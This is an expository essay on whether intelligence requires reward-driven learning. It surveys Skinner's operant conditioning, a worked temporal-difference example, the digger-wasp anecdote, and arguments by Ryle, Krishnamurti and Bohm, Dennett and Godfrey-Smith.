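# Whether intelligence can exist beyond reward-driven cycles of action and reaction

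## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by its consequences. Some psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists hold that all intelligent behaviour develops this way, as an animal or machine tries something, is rewarded or punished, and tries again. Others hold that behaviour produced this way is mechanical, and that intelligence needs goals or understanding of another kind. The two sides often mean different things by "goal", "reward" and "mechanical", so part of their dispute is about words rather than about animals and machines.

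The usual example is a hungry rat in a box with a lever. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1937) described how to train a rat that never presses the lever. The experimenter gives it food for coming near the lever, then only for lifting its nose towards it, then for raising the front of its body, then for touching the lever with its feet, and finally only for pressing it down. Skinner could use the same method to train rats to press with a force of 100 grams or hold the lever down for 30 seconds, though untrained rats seldom exceed 20 grams or two seconds. To someone who sees only the end result, a hungry rat crossing the box to press a lever for food looks intelligent, but someone who watched it being rewarded for each small movement may see only reaction.

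### Reflex, feedback and learning from consequences

"Action and reaction" covers at least three kinds of cycle. The first is the reflex, in which a stimulus triggers a response. Food makes a dog salivate, and after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had repeatedly paired food with a bell, the bell alone did too. The idea goes back to Descartes. According to Skinner's *The Concept of the Reflex in the Description of Behavior* (1931), Descartes held that an organism's movements are functions of the forces acting on it. This account explains a response without reference to what it achieves.

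A thermostat works by a feedback loop. It measures the temperature of the room, compares it with a setting, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The heating then raises the temperature that the thermostat measures, which narrows the gap between the temperature and the setting. The result of each action affects what the thermostat does next, but the rule it follows stays the same from one winter to the next.

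In reward learning, the results of behaviour change the rule that governs it. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more often later. Skinner insisted that the pressing is not a reflex, even if the rat presses only while a light is on. The light does not force the rat to press in the way that a shock to the leg forces the leg to bend. The experimenter has to wait for the rat to press, and the force of the press is not in fixed proportion to the strength of any stimulus, so Skinner measured how often the rat pressed instead of how hard.

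The philosopher John Dewey (1896), in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology*, had already attacked the reflex as the basic unit of behaviour. His example was a child who reaches for a candle. On the ordinary account, the light is a stimulus, reaching is the response, the burn is a new stimulus, and pulling the hand back is a new response. Dewey objected that the episode starts with an act of looking, in which movements of the head and eyes help determine what the child sees, and that the child must keep looking to guide the arm. The burn then changes what the child sees the next time, which is now a light that means pain on contact. If the burn only replaced the light with a different experience, the child could learn nothing about candles. "What we have is a circuit, not an arc," Dewey concluded. On this view, "stimulus" and "response" name the roles that events play in reaching some end,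 and one event can play both.

Dewey's objection to dividing behaviour into separate jerks is not an objection to mechanism. He wrote that the whole process, described physically, is a redistribution of mass in motion, like the burning of a log. He was also willing to describe the workings of a harvesting machine as an ordered sequence leading to an end, though he left open whether that end was real.

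Half a century later, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow answered in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a condition to reach, whereas a clock, though orderly, does not. Negative feedback keeps the torpedo on course, with signals from the target correcting its path according to how far off it is. The essay then uses "teleological" to mean "controlled by negative feedback", and on that definition feedback is enough for purpose. A thermostat would therefore qualify, though the essay does not discuss one.

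Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the work grew out of an attempt to predict the flight of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, but Rosenblueth and his colleagues took their evidence from medicine. A patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to drink from a glass swings the hand in wider and wider arcs until the water spills, just as a badly damped machine overshoots its target one way and then the other. This similarity is a good reason to think that bodies and machines share a method of control, but a weaker reason to think that a torpedo has a purpose in the same sense as the patient, because that conclusion depends mostly on how purpose is defined. Rosenblueth and his colleagues admit that the words "may be interpreted" in their definition are vague.

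Their claim that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback is even looser. A snake strikes too fast to correct itself on the way, and they classified the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. The claim holds only because the snake received a signal from the frog before striking. They also drew a distinction within feedback-controlled behaviour that bears more directly on intelligence. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs to where it predicts the mouse will be. They suggested that humans may differ from other mammals in how many such predictions they can combine.

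### The law of effect and operant conditioning

None of this explains how the rat came to press the lever. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect. Under this law, other things being equal, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection. Stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

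Thorndike saw that "satisfaction" might imply an unobservable mental state, so he defined it by behaviour. A satisfying state is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to get or keep. He also thought timing mattered a great deal. He wrote that if turning a button opened the doors of four boxes after one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds respectively, a cat would learn to escape the first quickly and would almost certainly never learn to escape the last.

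Thorndike claimed more broadly that the law of effect explains all learning when combined with a law of exercise, which says that repetition alone also strengthens a connection. He tried to explain imitation by these two laws. On his account, a child babbles, its parents reward the sounds that resemble words, and in time it talks. He also denied that needing a certain response helps an animal find it. He thought the difficulty only triggers responses the animal already has, and relief then strengthens one of them. So for Thorndike, an animal in the box is not searching for a way out, and he called learning "an instinct of its neurones". Dennett later defended the law of effect, but not as a reason to deny that animals have minds.

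Skinner kept the principle but made it more exact by distinguishing two kinds of behaviour. Respondent behaviour is a reaction to a particular stimulus, as salivation is to food. Operant behaviour occurs without any stimulus that an observer can match to it. In operant conditioning, the reinforcer depends on the response, so a rat gets food only if it presses the lever. In Pavlov's procedure, the reinforcer depends on the stimulus, so food follows the bell whatever the dog does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* points out that Skinner's account resembles natural selection. In both, variations occur, the environment keeps some of them, and the result looks purposeful even though the process involves no foresight.

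The word "reinforcer" has a well-known problem. If it means "whatever makes a response more frequent", then "reinforcers make responses more frequent" is true by definition and explains nothing. If it means food, the statement is sometimes false, because food may have no observable effect on how often even a hungry animal responds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, this was one of the problems that led behaviourists to new kinds of research. The same entry describes the trained rat as learning that pressing the lever causes food to appear, a description Thorndike would not have used. A strengthened connection between the light and pressing is different from knowledge of what pressing does, but a rat that presses when the light comes on could have either.

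### Agent, reward and value

Computer scientists turned trial-and-error learning into a mathematical problem called reinforcement learning, and much of the later argument uses its vocabulary. An *agent* is whatever learns and chooses, and the *environment* is everything it deals with. At each step the agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well things are going but doesn't show what the agent should have done. Punishment is a negative reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from it, now and later.

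An action that brings nothing at once may be the only way to something good. The agent therefore needs a way to pass credit back from a reward to the steps that led there. One common method, which Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out for philosophers, uses the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the value of action a in situation s, and R is the reward it has just received. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms together give a new estimate of the action's value, and the last term is the old estimate. The agent moves the old estimate towards the new one by a fraction set by the learning rate.

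In this example, a corridor has two steps. The first gives no reward, and the second gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The estimated values of both steps start at zero. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Run | Error at the first step | New value of the first step | Error at the last step | New value of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
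| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first run, the agent learns nothing about the first step because it doesn't yet know the value of what follows. On the second run, the first step's value rises to 2.25, even though that step brings no reward itself. With more runs, the values of the two steps approach 9 and 10.

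Something similar may have happened in Skinner's boxes. He recalled in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12* that the sound of the food dispenser had unintentionally become a reinforcer, and that a single reinforcement was then enough to establish lever-pressing. The sound would correspond to the middle of the corridor, since it already had value when the rat first pressed the lever.

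### Three readings of "driven by reward"

The claim that reward drives all intelligent behaviour can mean three things. Behaviour is *produced by reward* if it exists because similar behaviour brought reward in the past. It is *governed by reward* if the agent now chooses it because it expects a reward. It is *describable as maximising reward* if, whatever its cause, it would be optimal for some reward function, meaning a rule that assigns a reward to each situation or step.

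A hungry rat halfway through its training may fit all three. But a rat that has pressed thousands of times may keep pressing even when it is full and the pellets are worth nothing to it. Psychologists call such a response a habit. Past reward produced the habit, but the rat no longer presses because it expects a reward. Machines are a clearer case, because engineers sometimes stop a system's learning once it performs well enough, as Butlin notes, and let it run on a fixed policy. If all that remains of the policy is the instruction "light on: press", the machine will keep pressing whenever the light is on, even after someone has emptied the feeder.

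Expected reward can also cause a press that past reward did not produce. If a program has an accurate model of the box and a value of 10 for a pellet, it will calculate that it should press, and it will make its first press before any press of its own has brought a reward.

A network can be trained to copy the rat by showing it the right response to every situation, a method known as supervised learning. The copy presses exactly when the rat presses. If the rat's behaviour can be described as maximising food, so can the copy's, even though the copy has never received a reward and does not predict any. Butlin argues that the copy is not an agent, because describing what its presses are good for only reinterprets the examples it learned from, whereas the effect of each action on later rewards shaped the rat's policy. This conclusion depends on his view that agency lies in a system's history.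 Someone who considers only what a system is disposed to do now will find no difference between the rat and the copy. Butlin replies that an account based on reasoning in the moment has trouble distinguishing a game-playing program trained by reward from an image classifier, since neither reasons much before it responds.

Each reading needs different evidence. To test whether past reward produces all intelligent behaviour, one looks for intelligent behaviour that appeared without it. To test whether reward governs a behaviour now, one changes the value of the outcome and sees whether the behaviour changes. It is much easier to show that some reward function fits the behaviour, because one can often write a function that rewards the agent for exactly what it does. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward, is a claim of this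 last kind. It describes goals without specifying what causes behaviour.

### Definitions of intelligence

The answer can depend on how "intelligence" is defined. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist John McCarthy called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and said it comes in various kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. Asked for a solid definition that does not rely on comparison with humans, he answered "Not yet". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which the blog post *A Simple Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes, adds breadth by referring to an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". The trained rat fits McCarthy's definition well, but it fits Legg and Hutter's less well if all it can do is press one lever in one box.

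Both leave open what a goal is. If a goal is whatever negative feedback steers towards, a torpedo is slightly intelligent. But if having a goal requires understanding what one is doing, the rat may have no goals.

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reports that Hutter has also formulated intelligence as maximising a utility function, so by definition it can be described as maximising something. The Cambridge Dictionary definition, which Chen also cites, begins with the ability to "understand and learn well". Under that wording, a critic can rule out the rat without an experiment by denying that it understands. Marvin Minsky's formula, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, is based on whether a task would require intelligence if a human did it. How the task was done is irrelevant under this formula, so the rat and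 its copy must be judged the same.

To choose a definition, Chen borrows criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who asked whether a definition stays close to ordinary use, is exact and simple, and leads to new findings. Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether such a definition is right or wrong. By his criteria, McCarthy's wording is inexact because it depends so heavily on the word "goal". One advantage here is that it mentions neither reward nor understanding, so someone who accepts it still has to find out whether the rat's pressing depends on either.

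## Whether being mechanical rules out intelligence

People who call the trained rat mechanical may mean any of four things. They may mean that its behaviour is *fully caused*, so that the state of the rat and the box determines what it does next. They may mean that the rat is *rigid* and keeps doing the same thing after a change in circumstances has made that useless. They may mean that it is *repeating from memory* what it did before. Or they may mean that it acts *without grasping the point*, like a child reciting a prayer in a language they don't know.

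Being caused, repeating a fixed routine, and lacking understanding can occur separately. A chess program is fully caused, but it responds differently to different moves. A pianist can play a sonata from memory and understand it very well. A beginner making bread for the first time isn't repeating a routine, but he may have no idea why the dough has to rest.

Being fully caused is a weak reason to deny that something is intelligent. If human behaviour also has complete physical causes, the same reasoning rules out human intelligence. Someone who believes that human thought is not fully physically caused can avoid this result, but their argument then depends on that belief, not on anything about rats. Rigidity, repetition and lack of understanding look like more serious obstacles to intelligence, and philosophers have often used one insect to illustrate them.

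### The digger wasp

Female digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* feed their young on paralysed crickets. The wasp digs a burrow, stings a cricket, drags it to the entrance and leaves it there while she goes inside. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version of the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside. She comes out, brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. The wasp repeats this each time the experimenter moves the cricket, and Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times.

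Wooldridge thought the wasp's routine resembled a set of subroutines in a computer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is unknowing and mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett kept returning to the story over thirty years, and used it to describe the fear that humans are sphexish too, only less obviously.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the results had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre devised the test and published it in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she never changed her routine. But wasps in another colony of the same species stopped repeating the routine, some sooner than others, and dragged the cricket straight in. The next day, in a different place, he found wasps that repeated the routine every time. Fabre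 decided, without giving a reason, that the wasps that never changed were the normal case. This conclusion suited his belief that God had created each species with its behaviour.

Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on a related wasp that hunts grasshoppers. The wasp put her prey back at the door a few times, seven at most, and then took it straight in. Wooldridge had probably read about this, because his likely source, a popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, describes the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty trials. Wooldridge left out both the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story harder for readers to check.

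Later biologists found the same mixture. In the 1930s the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends found that a different digger wasp repeated the visit up to twenty times before dropping it. In 1959 Walter Teschner reported only three or four repeats in another species. In the largest study that Keijzer reports, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to 15 places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in from somewhere else, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

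None of this shows whether the wasps' behavior is fully caused. A wasp that repeats the visit 15 times and one that stops after three may both be acting exactly as their nervous systems determine.

Some wasps are rigid at this one step, but the rigidity may be useful. Brockmann thought wasps go back inside because prey can easily get stuck in the nest if they pull it in backwards. Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so they cannot skip it until they learn to turn somewhere else. He also watched a wasp whose caterpillar kept sliding away on a steep slope. After six failures she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, held it above the entrance, braked it with her legs while she turned, and drew it in.

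The wasp is a poor example of repetition from memory. Fabre took the routine to be instinct, and if he was right, the wasp isn't repeating something an earlier reward taught her. When memory does affect her behavior, it makes her more flexible. Baerends's wasps each looked after several nests at different stages. He gave them plaster nests so he could change the number of caterpillars inside, and found that one inspection affected how much food a wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next.

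It is harder to tell whether the wasp understands the purpose of what she does. An observer who wrongly thinks the visit is useless cannot infer much from her repeating it, although several philosophers concluded from the story that she does not understand. Breaking the pattern is not good evidence of understanding either, since she could have tried different movements until one worked.

Keijzer suggests two reasons why people kept retelling the wasp story. The first is that it suits both people who think that minds are separate from matter and materialists. The former can use it because it seems to show that insects have no real mind, and the latter can say that human intelligence is the same kind of mechanism with more parts. The second reason draws on a psychology experiment in which moving shapes that usually look alive stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves.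 A wasp may stop looking like an agent for the same reason when an experimenter can send it back to the beginning of its routine at will. Both suggestions are hypotheses, but they fit the fact that some philosophers kept using the story after they had read about the contrary results.

### Fixed ends, habits and single mechanisms

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James proposed a test of mind based on how rigid behaviour is, rather than on its causes. Iron filings move towards a magnet as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it leads to the magnet, while Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path as often as he needs to.

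Teschner's wasp on the slope does fairly well on James's test, because she changed her method and kept her goal. Fabre's wasp does badly. The trained rat's result depends on what it does when someone moves the lever to another wall. The torpedo that Rosenblueth and his colleagues called purposeful has a mixed result, because it changes course when the ship turns, but a net would stop it as the card stops the filings. The test therefore seems to measure how many kinds of obstacle a creature can get round, but doesn't settle how many are enough.

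Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, was more interested in what happens between one performance and the next. When people act from habit, he thought, each performance copies the one before. When they use an intelligent capacity, each performance can change the next, because they are still learning. His example was a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind, who thinks about what he is doing, stays ready for emergencies and tries things out. Ryle held that drill produces habits, while training, which includes criticism and example, produces intelligent capacities. (The psychologists' sense of "habit", which covers the full rat that goes on pressing, is a different one.)

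Reward could be involved in both drill and training, so Ryle's distinction doesn't class everything that reward produces as unintelligent. But Ryle required more of intelligence than openness to change. He would not call a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, however perfect its tricks, because intelligence means "to regulate one's actions and not merely to be well-regulated". Each reward still changes what a half-trained rat does, while a fully trained rat just presses the lever. If openness to change were enough, the half-trained rat would be the more intelligent one, but the experimenter did most of the regulating in Skinner's box.

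Jonathan Bennett (1976) held in *Linguistic Behaviour* that explaining behaviour by a goal is justified only where no single mechanism explains it. One simple device accounts for everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants the room to be warm adds nothing. Now suppose that an animal escapes heat by running on open ground, digging in sand and swimming near water, and that a different mechanism produces each response. Saying that the animal does whatever will cool it identifies what the three responses share, which describing each mechanism separately would not, and lets us predict that it will look for shade under a tree.

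Bennett's condition allows an animal to be mechanical in every detail and still have goals, since each response may have a complete physical explanation. The condition's weakness is that the number of mechanisms depends on how one describes them. If reinforcement built all three of the animal's responses, one could count it as a single mechanism that explains them all. But reinforcement explains how the animal acquired the responses, whereas the goal was supposed to explain its behaviour today, and what makes it dig today may be quite different from what makes it swim.

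### Krishnamurti and Bohm on thought and intelligence

Unlike James, Ryle and Bennett, the Indian religious thinker Jiddu Krishnamurti, who died in 1986, and the physicist David Bohm left no room for a mechanism to be intelligent. They worked out their view in conversation, so its premises are scattered. *On Intelligence* records their discussion of it at Brockwood Park, England, on 7 October 1972. *Intelligence, Computers and the Mechanical Mind* records a seminar in Rishi Valley, India, on 30 December 1980, where Krishnamurti returned to the subject. Another Krishnamurti dialogue with the same title is undated. Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

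1. Thought runs in a cycle. Experience leaves knowledge, which memory keeps. Thought draws on memory and leads to action, and people learn from the action and begin again.
2. This cycle is repetitive, and so it is mechanical. Reward and punishment belong to it.
3. Whatever thought produces is mechanical as well.
4. Intelligence is not mechanical.
5. Therefore intelligence is not a product of thought.

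In the undated dialogue, Krishnamurti mentions punishment and reward only once, in passing, among the ordinary ways people come to understand things. His argument is directed at all thinking that relies on past experience, including learning from reward. It would apply equally to a historian who draws on wide reading to write a book.

Krishnamurti gives some support for the cycle. He describes how experience becomes knowledge and how knowledge shapes the next action, and he asks his listeners to watch this happen in their own minds. Someone who believes in trial-and-error learning could agree with almost everything up to this point.

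The word "repetitive" causes trouble because a process can go through the same steps each time and produce different results. The learning agent in the corridor applied one formula on every run, but its estimates changed. Krishnamurti says that people learn from the action before the cycle begins again. Ryle thinks such learning separates intelligent practice from habit, while Krishnamurti counts it as part of the mechanism. So they could agree about everything a mountaineer did while testing a foothold and still disagree about whether he was being intelligent.

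The conclusion depends equally on the claim that thought can only produce mechanical things. If thought is mechanical and intelligence is not, they are different things, but thought might still produce intelligence. At the start of the 1980 seminar, Krishnamurti states that if intelligence is the product of thought, then intelligence is mechanical, but he offers no argument for this. It is not obvious that a product must share the character of the process that made it, since a loom repeats the same movements and can weave a picture in which no part repeats.

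Bohm said in 1972 that he and Krishnamurti could "take for granted" that thought does not produce intelligence. When Krishnamurti asked why, Bohm replied that thought is mechanical and intelligence is not. They explained "mechanical" only later, when Krishnamurti described it as "repetitive, measurable, comparative" and Bohm added "dependent".

Bohm saw that this last addition was awkward, because intelligence seems not to operate when the brain is unhealthy and so appears to depend on the brain. He answered that intelligence might need a brain in order to exist without the brain determining its content, just as a person needs food to exist but what he eats doesn't determine everything he thinks. Bohm compared the brain to an electrical instrument whose needle stays still when two sides of a circuit are in balance. He suggested that the quietness of the brain is the operation of intelligence.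 This answer shows that the view is consistent but gives no reason to think it is true.

At the 1980 seminar, Krishnamurti met more resistance from Asit Chandmal ("A.C." in the transcript), who reported what computer scientists were trying to do. Chandmal objected at once, saying, "Intelligence can be the product of thought." He said the computer scientists believed this and were studying thinking for that reason. When Krishnamurti repeated that thought does not produce intelligence, Chandmal answered that he didn't know that.

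A little later he gave way. He reasoned that if thought could produce intelligence, then everything that is thought would be intelligence, which is plainly false. Krishnamurti had just mentioned the atom bomb and war as products of thought. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Ovens produce bread, but not everything that comes out of an oven is bread. Some thought could be intelligent and some not, which is how most people would describe it. Bohm had made much the same point in 1972, when he said that people distinguish intelligent thought from unintelligent thought. Krishnamurti had replied that it takes intelligence to tell them apart. That may be so, but that intelligence could itself be a kind of thought.

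Chandmal didn't concede everything. When Krishnamurti described a mind free of memory and time as intelligent, Chandmal asked why he called that intelligence. Krishnamurti answered that the complete denial of thought *is* intelligence. If that is a definition, it rules out thought producing intelligence, and the argument no longer concerns what psychologists or computer scientists mean by the word. Krishnamurti sometimes used the ordinary meaning himself. In *Thought and the Awakening of Intelligence*, the edited version of the 1972 dialogue, he remarks that a person can be "terribly intelligent" and still be chaotic, and Bohm suggests that intelligence may then be operating in a limited sphere. Someone who believes in trial and error could reply that they only set out to explain this limited kind.

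The premise that intelligence is not mechanical therefore depends largely on introspection. In the undated dialogue, Krishnamurti led his listeners to a point where they could find no way to understand without using thought, and told them to stay stuck there. He said that another perception takes place when a person is really stuck. One listener, Sarjit Siddhoo, reported that the movement of the mind had stopped, but only very briefly. Krishnamurti replied that this meant Siddhoo was not stuck. If every report of failure is taken to mean that the person has not yet done it properly, no such report can count against the claim. Chandmal described a similar difficulty in 1980. He said that he saw the point in Krishnamurti's company but that it was overwhelmed when he went away, and that seeing it had not made him intelligent.

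How sudden insight feels is poor evidence about what produces it. A solution that arrives all at once may well feel unlike working something out, but it could still be the result of a search the person was not aware of making.

Better machines could not refute Krishnamurti either, because he expected computers to think better and faster than people and took this as a sign of how mechanical thought is.

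### Dennett's argument for the law of effect

Dennett reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that nobody has explained intelligence until they have shown how something without intelligence could produce it. *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1975) starts from the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything. Valéry meant two parts of one inventor, one that makes up combinations and one that chooses among them. Dennett's argument, which also appears in his collection *Brainstorms* (1981), has three premises.

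1. An explanation of intelligence may not presuppose intelligence.
2. Only a process that generates options and selects among them can meet this demand.
3. The law of effect describes such a process.

So a version of the law of effect must have a place in any adequate explanation of intelligence.

Dennett illustrated the demand in the first premise with the way programmers work. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English may begin by imagining a committee inside it, with one member to recognise questions and another to find the subject of the sentence. This explains nothing yet, because every member needs to be intelligent. So the programmer gives each member a committee of its own, whose members have simpler jobs. The process ends when the jobs are simple enough for a machine to do, such as picking the larger of two numbers.

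Dennett argued that this assumes only that psychology should leave no intelligence unexplained, not that minds are machines. If the smallest parts of a theory need no intelligence, any fool could do their tasks by following rules. Church's thesis is roughly the claim that a computer can carry out any procedure of that kind, so a machine could do these tasks too. Dennett admitted that nobody can prove Church's thesis and that he was assuming a complete psychology is possible.

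Krishnamurti would probably not accept this last assumption. An intelligence whose truth depends on no condition, and that no process brings about, is what Dennett calls unexplained. Krishnamurti's view is therefore not an alternative to the law of effect as an account of how anyone becomes intelligent. He could still be right, because some things may have no explanation.

Dennett supported the second premise with an argument about where new designs come from. A system that learns ends up with a new design, and the information that distinguishes this design from all others must have a source. If all of it comes from outside, as when a programmer rewrites a program, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system was only following a plan that an earlier process must have made. In the remaining cases, the old design leaves the new one partly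 open, and something that nobody designed must determine the rest. Such contributions will do better than chance only if something tests them and keeps the good ones. Dennett described the argument as intuitive and sketchy.

Dennett agreed with critics that the law of effect, as Thorndike and Skinner understood it, is still not enough. People, and even monkeys, often work out what to do without first being rewarded for it. He proposed that some creatures carry a second environment inside them. He defined this "inner environment" as any region inside the creature that can affect, and be affected by, the parts of the brain that might come to control behaviour. It strengthens some possible behaviours, as food does for the rat, but does so before the creature has tried any of them.

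A rat might, for example, have one possible pattern of control that would send it towards a lever and another that would send it towards an electrified grid. An ordinary rat has to touch the grid to find out that it gives a shock. A rat with a good inner environment will suppress the second pattern and never get the shock. Dennett, quoting the philosopher Karl Popper, said this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". On his account, a good inner environment can arise by natural selection, without a designer. If the inner environment varies between creatures, some will be born with one that favours harmful behaviour, many with one that makes no difference, and a few with one that usually favours what works. Those few will learn faster and more safely than their rivals, and will tend to survive.

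The inner environment can only sort physical features of the brain, so these must correlate reliably with what they would do if they controlled behaviour. Otherwise selecting among them would be no better than chance. Dennett added that experience, including experience of reward, could change the inner environment after birth, and a creature would then learn how to learn better.

He later arranged these possibilities as a tower in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Each floor adds a new place where selection can happen.

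| Creature | Where the options come from | What removes the bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Genetic mutation | Death or failure to breed |
| Skinnerian | Behaviour the creature tries out | Punishment or lack of reward |
| Popperian | Behaviour the creature considers but does not perform | A test inside the creature |
| Gregorian | Ideas and tools that others have passed on, especially through language | Largely the experience of others |

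The wasp in Wooldridge's story would be Darwinian, because natural selection fixed her routine and nothing that happens to her changes it. Skinner's rat is Skinnerian. The program that uses its model of the box to calculate that it should press is Popperian. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, don't need to test everything themselves, even in thought. Someone who reads that a mushroom is poisonous can avoid it without first tasting it or working out what it would do.

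Dennett's conclusion is weaker than it may look, because selection differs from reward. A mutation that helps an animal survive does not reward the animal, and an inner test could reject whatever breaks a rule without scoring how well things are going. If Dennett is right, a process with the same form as reward learning lies behind all intelligence. That doesn't show that past rewards produced every intelligent act, still less that intelligent creatures are always pursuing a reward.

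### Whether selection is the only way

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, admires Dennett's paper but doubts that selection alone explains intelligence. His *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018) adds a kind of creature that Dennett's tower left out. These "Humean creatures", named after the philosopher David Hume, can learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that the bell predicted food. They can learn this without trying anything out or getting a reward.

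He describes a simple way for an animal to learn. Two neurons, A and B, both connect to a third, C. A responds to food, B responds to a bell, and at first only A can make C fire. If the bell regularly comes with food, B will be active when A makes C fire. A rule that strengthens links between neurons that are active together can then strengthen the link from B to C, until B can make C fire without A. This helps the animal get ready for food when it hears the bell, but the process does not generate alternatives or test whether the new link leads to anything good. An animal could therefore learn this way even if it could not tell good outcomes from bad ones.

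If lever-pressing predicts food, a purely Humean animal, which learns only by association, can learn to expect food whenever the lever goes down. But it has no reason to press the lever again, and Godfrey-Smith observes that the lever will not normally go down if the animal just waits. An animal that learns from consequences tends to press it again because pressing brought food. Some specialists doubt that the two kinds of learning are so distinct, because a rat might learn that the experience of pressing predicts food just as a dog learns that a bell does. Godfrey-Smith accepts that they are hard to separate in experiments but thinks they differ in principle.

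Learning from association and learning from consequences also seem to have spread differently among animals. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 review by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng, in which learning from association turns up almost everywhere biologists have looked, even in a worm with 302 neurons. Reports of learning from consequences come from a much smaller group of animals, all of which can also learn from association. Godfrey-Smith is cautious about this pattern because an animal may be able to learn in ways that no experiment has yet shown.

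Dennett could reply that what the dog learns still depends on selection, because natural selection gave the dog its response to food and the rule for strengthening links between its neurons. This is a fair reply if the second premise means that every useful design goes back to selection at some point, but then the premise supports Darwin more than Thorndike. To show that psychology needs the law of effect, Dennett has to show that learning within a lifetime is itself a process of selection, and the link between B and C looks like a counterexample. If this link counts as "selected" just because the brain might have strengthened others instead, it is hard to think of any change that would not count as selection.

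An experiment that Godfrey-Smith reports is harder for a defender of the premise to dismiss than salivating at a bell, which is not very intelligent. Rats drank something sweet that tasted of both orange and lime. Some then drank unsweetened lime, while others drank sweet lime. The first group later showed a stronger preference for orange than the second, as though they had worked out that the sweetness must have come from the orange. Sweetness is a reward, so the experiment doesn't show learning without reward. But the rats changed their estimate of orange without tasting it again, so no response to orange had been tried and strengthened in the meantime.

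Godfrey-Smith also objects to how Dennett uses the Popperian floor. Dennett sometimes counts a creature as Popperian if it uses information from its surroundings to avoid trying behaviours completely at random. By that standard fish qualify, as would any animal that can learn by association. But an animal can narrow its options this way without assessing where they would lead. A fish that avoids dark water because it has learned to associate it with danger has not considered going in and rejected the idea. The law of effect has moved inside a creature only if something inside it judges the consequences of each option. Godfrey-Smith thinks humans can do this, and possibly some other mammals and birds. If he is right, much of the flexible behaviour that Dennett wants to explain by inner selection may have another explanation.

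One possibility is a grasp of causes. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean animal may learn to look for fruit when it is windy. A Skinnerian animal may learn to shake branches if it happens to shake one and fruit falls. A third kind of animal could see the fruit fall and realise that it can shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and his colleagues set up a similar situation with a puzzle box in 2014. Two-year-old children found the new way to get the reward, but New Caledonian crows, known for using tools, did not. The crows repeated whatever had brought them food. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether the children had to run through the options in their heads first. If they did, they were Popperian creatures and Dennett's premise survives. If they could see what to do without comparing alternatives, they found a new behaviour without generating and testing.

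Ryle's demand that an intelligent agent regulate its own actions raises a further problem. The philosopher Benjamin Elzinga argued in 2023 that know-how requires forward-looking self-regulation. Selection by reward depends on what followed a response last time, but the mountaineer on the ice has to adjust to what is about to happen. If he shifts his weight because he feels a foothold about to give way, he is acting before he can learn from the result.

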